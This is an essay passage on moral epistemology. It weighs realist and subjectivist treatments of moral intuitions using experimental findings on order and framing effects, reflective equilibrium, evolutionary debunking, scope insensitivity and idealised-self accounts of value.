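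The two views therefore disagree about what counts as a mistake. Martin thinks dancing is degrading and his sister thinks it is harmless. A realist will conclude that at least one of them is wrong, while a subjectivist can allow that both are right about their own values. The subjectivist can still say Martin is wrong if he has mistaken his parents' opinion for his own, or if he objects to dancing only because of a false belief about it, but not simply because of what he values.

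Inconsistency is also a bigger problem for the realist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses three claims that each seem true to many people: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally important difference between the two cases. A realist has to reject one of these, because facts cannot contradict each other. It is less clear why a subjectivist should. Carlsmith compares the usual method of ethics to fitting a curve to data, accepting a few misses to get a simple line. If there are no moral facts for the line to describe, someone could draw one that passes through every intuition she has, or draw none. One of Carlsmith's realist friends takes the three claims very seriously but expects he would stop if he gave up realism.

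Suppose someone judges an act differently depending on the order in which she reads two questions. If the order is irrelevant, a realist will say she was wrong at least once. A subjectivist might say the same, or might suspect that she had no settled view until she was asked, as with constructed preferences. On either view her answer is weak evidence, so it matters how often this happens.

### How steady moral intuitions are

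Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, studied moral dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They found that the order in which people read the cases affected their judgements, and that professional philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

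All participants read the Switch case, in which a person flips a switch to send a runaway boxcar down a sidetrack, where it kills one person. They also read either Push, in which he pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Size of the effect (d) |
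|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The last column, d, divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of people's answers. A d of 0.62 means that a person who read Switch second would rate it worse than a person who read it first about two times in three, compared with half the time if order made no difference. On average, people rated flipping the switch slightly good when they read it first and slightly bad when they read it second, presumably because they had just condemned a similar act. Order hardly changed their ratings of pushing the hiker.

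Wording had a larger effect. In one case, a disease would kill 800 people. One programme was certain to save 200 of them, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the options described how many would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

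These figures put an upper limit on how many people had a stable view, though they do not show who would have changed their minds, because different people read each version first. At least 79 − 32 = 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other wording, so at most 53% had a view that the wording could not change. Similarly, 24% of people rated pushing and switching as equally bad after reading Switch first and 45% did after reading Push first, so at most 79% had a stable view on whether the two were equally bad.

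Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the other participants, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. These last comparisons involved fewer people, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

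The disease case is not typical. In 2021 Kelsey McDonald and colleagues pooled results from more than a hundred articles on how people's responses to moral problems change when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The average effect size (d) was about 0.5, which fell to about 0.2 after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish striking results. An effect of 0.2 is small, since a person who read one version would give a higher rating than a person who read the other about 56% of the time. In a 2016 review of earlier experiments, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80% of the judgements would have been the same in either frame.

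A changed answer is not always a mistake, either. David Mandel has argued that people may understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, the two versions describe different prospects, and it is reasonable to choose differently. Some supposed biases may also not exist. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post at Daily Nous, discusses a later study of five of them. According to the post, moral philosophers were not immune, but one bias that earlier work had found in philosophers, judging an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, is probably not a real effect.

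So a person who consults her intuition about an unfamiliar case has a fair chance of giving an answer that would stay the same if the case were reworded. That chance varies a good deal from case to case, and she can't judge it from how certain she feels or how much philosophy she has read. Stability is also a low standard. Martin's view of dancing has not changed in twenty years, but that doesn't show that it is right.

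### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that treats intuitions as evidence that can be overruled. A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. She is in reflective equilibrium when nothing is left to revise.

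Someone might accept all three claims about the suit. She is surest that she must save the nearby child, so she looks for a difference between that child and the distant one. She might suggest that only she can save the child in the pond, whereas thousands of people could give to charity. To test this, she imagines ten strangers standing by the pond, doing nothing. If she thinks she would still have to wade in, the presence of other possible rescuers cannot excuse her, and she must find another difference or give up the suit. She learns something about her own view this way, but not what to do.

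The usual objection is that this only makes prejudices more consistent. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making a set of judgements fit together gives nobody a reason to believe them unless some of them were credible to begin with. Martin could reach equilibrium by deciding that his sister degrades herself too. His beliefs would then be more consistent, but most people outside his family would think them worse.

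There is some evidence that irrelevant influences on a judgement can also affect the principle meant to explain it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In both Push and Drop, a death is the means of saving others, so which case participants read should not affect whether they accept the doctrine. But 60% of the non-philosophers who had read Push accepted it, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop. Those who read Push seem to have disliked the shove and then accepted a principle about something else. Among the philosophers the gap was smaller (63% and 57%) and could have been due to chance. The evidence on order is less consistent, since philosophers' support for the doctrine depended on the order of the cases in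 2012 but not in 2015.

Rawls later said that the search should include rival moral theories and the arguments for them, and other philosophers have added what is known about where moral judgements come from. This weakens the objection. Martin would have to consider that his parents could have taught him to despise card games just as successfully. But under this method he still has to decide how much that should count against his view, which requires some account of which origins are suspect.

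### Discounting intuitions with a suspect origin

In 2005, Peter Singer argued that our revulsion at pushing a hiker to their death should not count against doing so to save five people. He drew on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered killing someone at close quarters than when they considered killing from a distance. Singer suggested that this reaction evolved when people could hurt each other only at close quarters, and that switches came too late for people to evolve a similar reaction to killing with them. He saw no moral importance in how long ago a method of killing became available.

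The Drop case gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between Push and Switch this argument would remove. On average, people rated Push 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Push and Switch differ by 1.6 points, and half of that difference remains in Drop, where a lever replaces the hands. If the evolved aversion is to physical contact, Singer's argument removes 0.8 points. The other 0.8 seems to come from the thought that one may not use a person's body to stop a boxcar, and a debunker would need a separate account of what is wrong with that thought.

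Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever most improves the lives of everyone affected. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether the theory or people's moral intuitions are at fault when the two clash. Psychology can help by showing what triggers the intuitions, but it cannot settle the question, because someone has to judge whether those triggers matter morally. Utilitarians hope that the triggers do not matter for most of the intuitions that trouble them.

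A more radical worry is that the argument undermines all judgements about value. Sharon Street pointed out in 2006 that natural selection has also shaped people's dislike of pain and their concern for their children. If selection favoured whatever attitudes helped people to reproduce, correct or not, then on a realist view people would be extraordinarily lucky to have ended up with the right ones. Singer has suggested that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is more reasoned and less like an emotional reflex. That may be true, but people's ability to reason and their interest in being fair also have origins, so the same argument may apply to them.

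Street concluded that realism is false, not that nothing is valuable. For a subjectivist, the origin of an attitude is an objection to it only if learning of that origin would change how she feels. A mother who hears that evolution explains her love for her son will probably go on loving him and see no reason to stop. Martin might be shaken to discover that his father took up the campaign against dancing after losing a girlfriend to a dancer. So debunking can be a good way for a subjectivist to find out which attitudes she is prepared to keep, but she has to consider each one separately and see how she reacts.

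### Letting arithmetic overrule

Some intuitions look defective regardless of where they came from. *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a survey in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88. A common explanation is that people imagine a single exhausted bird covered in oil and offer an amount that reflects how sad it makes them, so the number of birds has almost no effect.

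The survey is weaker evidence against intuition than it seems. Each group saw only one number, so no one gave contradictory answers. And if $80 is roughly what a person can spare for wildlife, he might sensibly offer it however many birds it would save. To match the first group's four cents a bird, each person in the third group would have had to offer $8,000. An Israeli experiment is harder to explain by people's budgets. Psychologists asked for contributions to a costly treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total needed in both cases. People gave far more to the single child.

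In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues against looking for a hidden moral truth in such results. If the presence of seven other sick children made saving this one less valuable, then so should the billions of other children in the world, and hardly anyone believes that. He thinks people fail to multiply, and this can defeat their own aims. A donor who finds saving 5,000 lives about as worthwhile as saving 50,000 might spend $100 on five projects that save 5,000 each, when the same money would have paid for one that saved 50,000. She would then save half as many people as she could have, and she would regret it if she cares about the total.

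Yudkowsky's slogan for setting intuition aside is "shut up and multiply". He restricts it to quantities and probabilities, and to cases where the result matters much more than how one gets there. He would rather music were composed by people than by unfeeling programs, even if the tunes were the same, so he does not think that every value reduces to a sum. But where he does apply the slogan, he accepts even the conclusion that one person should be tortured for fifty years to prevent an unimaginably large number of people from each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Many people regard that conclusion as a good reason to stop reasoning this way.

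Yudkowsky's essay answers Paul Gowder, who had objected that utilitarian conclusions also rest on intuition. Yudkowsky agrees, and says there is nothing else to argue from. One of his readers replied that the slogan then just means he likes proportionality more than the warm feeling of helping one child. The reader has a point, but the donor with $100 doesn't have to be told to like proportionality. She already wants to save as many people as she can, and by multiplying she can see that her way of spending the money fails to do that.

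### The same consistency in reverse

In *Shut Up and Divide?*, Wei Dai (2010) accepted that it is crazy for concern to ignore numbers, but drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that he did not care enormously about humanity as a whole and, since humanity consists of individuals, decided that it made no sense to care much about any one stranger. He had been wondering why he felt so little interest in the trial of Amanda Knox, an American student accused of murder in Italy, which other LessWrong users were following closely.

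In the bird survey, for example, a person can either trust the first group's answer and multiply it or trust the third group's answer and divide it.

| Birds saved | What people offered | Multiplying from the first answer | Dividing from the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $0.88 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $800 | $8.80 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $8,000 | $88 |

The last two columns are both consistent, but a bird is worth four cents in one and less than a twentieth of a cent in the other. A person who wants only to be consistent has no reason to prefer either column.

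Someone might reply that people see what is at stake more clearly when they look at one victim. Their small response to large numbers would then be a failure of imagination, which multiplying would correct. I would find this persuasive about suffering if it came from a realist, who can claim that there is a real value to see.

A subjectivist can rely only on her own two reactions, so she has to ask why she should favor the vivid one. People also overreact to vivid things, as when someone becomes afraid to fly after reading about a crash.

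According to Wei Dai, both ways of retraining the emotions seem to have worked. Yudkowsky has devoted his life to humanity's future, and Wei Dai can skip news of a possible injustice without a second thought. This makes the choice harder to check afterwards, because each man can now introspect and find feelings that agree with his policy. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai adds that emotions can change a person's considered values in ways that person can't predict, and suggests that some people adopt clear principles to stop their values from drifting.

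He also mentions a third option, without endorsing it. People could keep their insensitivity to numbers, as they keep their capacity for boredom, and count it as part of what they value. Many people do something like this. One of his readers recalled a religious tract about a man who could not justify spending money even on food while others starved. Toby Ord, who founded a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, advised deciding about once a year how much to give and then living on the rest without agonising. That advice is sensible, but its limit on giving was not derived by multiplication.

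### Whether the arguments go in a circle

Singer, Yudkowsky and the woman at the pond each set one intuition aside by trusting another. Singer relies on the judgement that using one's hands and using a lever are morally alike, Yudkowsky on the judgement that a life's worth does not depend on who else is alive, and the woman on the judgement that the presence of ten idle strangers does not excuse her. Yudkowsky extends the point to logic. People accept that if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true, ultimately because it seems right and still seems right when they examine it.

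Whether this is vicious depends on what each intuition is supposed to get from the others. If an intuition had no credibility until another one vouched for it, the situation would be like that of the neighbours who borrow from each other when none of them has any money. But if each has a little credibility of its own, they can support one another as witnesses do. Suppose that two people answer a yes-or-no question, that either answer is equally likely beforehand, and that each of them is right 70% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

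(0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58,

or about 84%. The calculation assumes that they make their mistakes independently. If one witness told the other what to say, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion.

Martin's judgements about dancing, modesty and his sister agree with each other, but they all come from his parents, so his equilibrium rests on one source of evidence rather than three. The judgement that distance does not matter to how badly a child needs help has better support, because it comes from people with very different upbringings and from thinking about cases that have little to do with charity.

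Brandt could still ask where the 70% came from. A realist can't answer by citing more intuitions, and he has no independent list of moral facts to check them against. A subjectivist is better placed to answer, because if something seems valuable to a person, that is some evidence that she values it. But the experiments on self-knowledge suggest that she shouldn't set the figure too high. So the circle need not be vicious as a way of gathering evidence, but it doesn't address the demand for authority, which is one of the four demands that produce a regress.

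An argument against all intuitions at once is harder to defend. Its premises seem true to the person who offers it, but if the argument is right, that is no reason to accept them.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

A subjectivist might respond by deferring to a wiser version of herself. Arneson and Lewis both appealed to what people would want or value under better conditions. This works well for the man with the plastic apple, who would stop wanting to eat it once he knew it was plastic. Carlsmith doubts that it helps much beyond such cases. If the right answer is whatever a person would conclude after reflecting, then she could reach any conclusion, even that she should fill the world with bricks, and be right because she had reached it.

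Carlsmith illustrates the doubt by imagining a descendant of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. The descendant wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain, except to say that it is a little like happiness, although he doesn't think the patterns are conscious. The alternative is a meadow full of happy puppies, and he warns that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether the descendant has understood something precious or has simply turned into someone else. The descendant got his information through a procedure that was meant to be ideal, but that doesn't answer the question, because one has to decide whether to trust the procedure.

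Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel with no false statements or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists. A generous person has to decide whether her ideal self will have read it. She would now call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had helped her see the truth. If she uses her present attitudes to choose the procedure, the result may inherit their faults, as it would if Martin excluded every conversation that might make him less ashamed. If she uses her idealised attitudes, she must already know which idealisation to use.

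He concludes that people can consult these imagined selves and give them more or less authority, but cannot hand the decision over to them. This seems right, and it makes idealisation more useful as a source of advice than as a definition of what is valuable. Martin can learn something by asking what he would think if he had grown up in his friend's house, but he still has to decide whether that version of himself would be a better judge than he is.

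### Systematic ethics without moral facts

If there are no moral facts and no ideal self to obey, a person might see no point in having general principles. She could follow her intuitions case by case and ignore any argument with an unpleasant conclusion. Carlsmith considers an argument that many people would like to ignore. It starts with five billion people whose lives each have a value of 100, where any life above zero is worth living.

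1. Raise everyone to 101 and add five billion people at 1. This seems better, since it helps everyone who exists and the extra lives are worth living.
2. Now give all ten billion people 52. This also seems better, since the average was 51, the total is higher and nobody is worse off than anybody else.
3. If the second world is better than the first, and the third is better than the second, then the third is better than the first.

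By this reasoning, ten billion people at welfare level 52 are better than five billion at 100. With small enough improvements, one can repeat the steps until the best world contains an immense population, which Carlsmith describes as lizards, whose lives are barely worth living.

Scott Alexander, reviewing a book on the moral importance of the future, answered that he would keep the first world and decline to play. If someone proved that his principles required something terrible, he would change them or refuse to extend them that far. He later acknowledged that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else. Carlsmith agrees that someone who rejects moral facts never has to accept the lizards. But the argument still shows that she cannot have everything she wanted, because she must give up one of the three steps.

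Two common explanations of why she should care do not satisfy him. The first is that some people happen to like consistency. Nate Soares, for example, finds that he cares more about his friends than about strangers, but disapproves of favoring people because of an accident of time and place, and he says he is built to care about resolving such conflicts. But if people merely liked consistency, they might weigh it against other things they like, such as stamp collecting, whereas philosophers treat it as a fixed requirement. The second explanation is that a trader can take money from someone with inconsistent preferences, as he could from Nora with her two bets. That gives Nora a reason not to trade with him, but it gives little reason to change to a person who holds all three claims about the suit, since no trader can profit from her.

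Carlsmith starts from the view that ethics is a very general way of deciding what to do, not a description of something outside the person deciding. On this view, consistency matters for a more ordinary reason. A woman with $500 in her hand can believe all three claims about the suit, but she will either buy it or send the money. If she hasn't decided which claim to give up, her choice will depend on something else, such as whether she passed the shop or the charity's poster first. The people who read about the boxcar were in that position without knowing it. Systematic thought can also help people notice what their intuitions had let them overlook, as it did for some who had never thought about slavery or factory farming.

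Carlsmith wants a way of doing philosophy that supports the person doing it. He thinks Alexander is right to refuse to give up something he loves just because of a proof he doesn't trust. But a slaveholder could have defended his way of life in the same words. A subjectivist cannot tell the slaveholder that he has overlooked a moral fact, but she can show him what his principles imply and what he would see if he looked. If he remains unmoved, she can oppose him.

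### Testing an intuition

A person can usually do better than accept her first intuition, though none of this gives a rule for when to trust one. Suppose Nora has $80 to give away. She has received a letter with a photograph of a sick girl called Ana, and another about a clinic that treats eight children for the same money. She feels strongly that she should help Ana.

She can begin by changing how the letters present the choice. If the clinic's letter had a photograph of one of the eight, with a name and an age, she might feel the same pull towards the clinic. Imagining this for a few seconds may not be enough, since it had no effect on the philosophers. Reading both versions together is also a poor test, because people's second answers tend to follow their first. She would do better to rewrite the letters and come back to them on different days, or to show one version to each of several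 friends.

If her feeling changes, she will want to know the cause. She can look for it by changing one thing at a time, first altering the number of children while keeping the photograph, then removing the photograph while keeping the name. Asking herself why she prefers Ana is not a good way to find out, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave. If the photograph turns out to be the cause, she has to judge whether a photograph is a reason to help someone, and she will probably think it isn't. If the cause were that Ana is her cousin's daughter, she might well think that was a reason to help.

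Nora's choices can show whether she holds to a principle when doing so means giving something up. Yudkowsky mentions people who insist that no amount of money is worth a human life and then drive an extra mile to save $10, despite the small risk of death. If Nora tells herself that numbers do not matter when children are ill, she could look at how she chose between two hospitals for her own neighbourhood fund. A mismatch doesn't prove that she should give up the principle rather than change her choices. The smoker's choices conflict with what she says, and many people would side with what she says.

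Finally, she can wait and ask again. The women who gave reasons for choosing a poster were less pleased with it a few weeks later, and a strong feeling about a letter may fade sooner. If she still wants to help Ana after a fortnight, and after seeing the clinic's children, the wish is less likely to be a product of the photograph. She will learn less from waiting if she has spent the fortnight training herself to multiply or to divide. She should also write down her first answer, because if her view changes, she may come to believe she had always held the new one.
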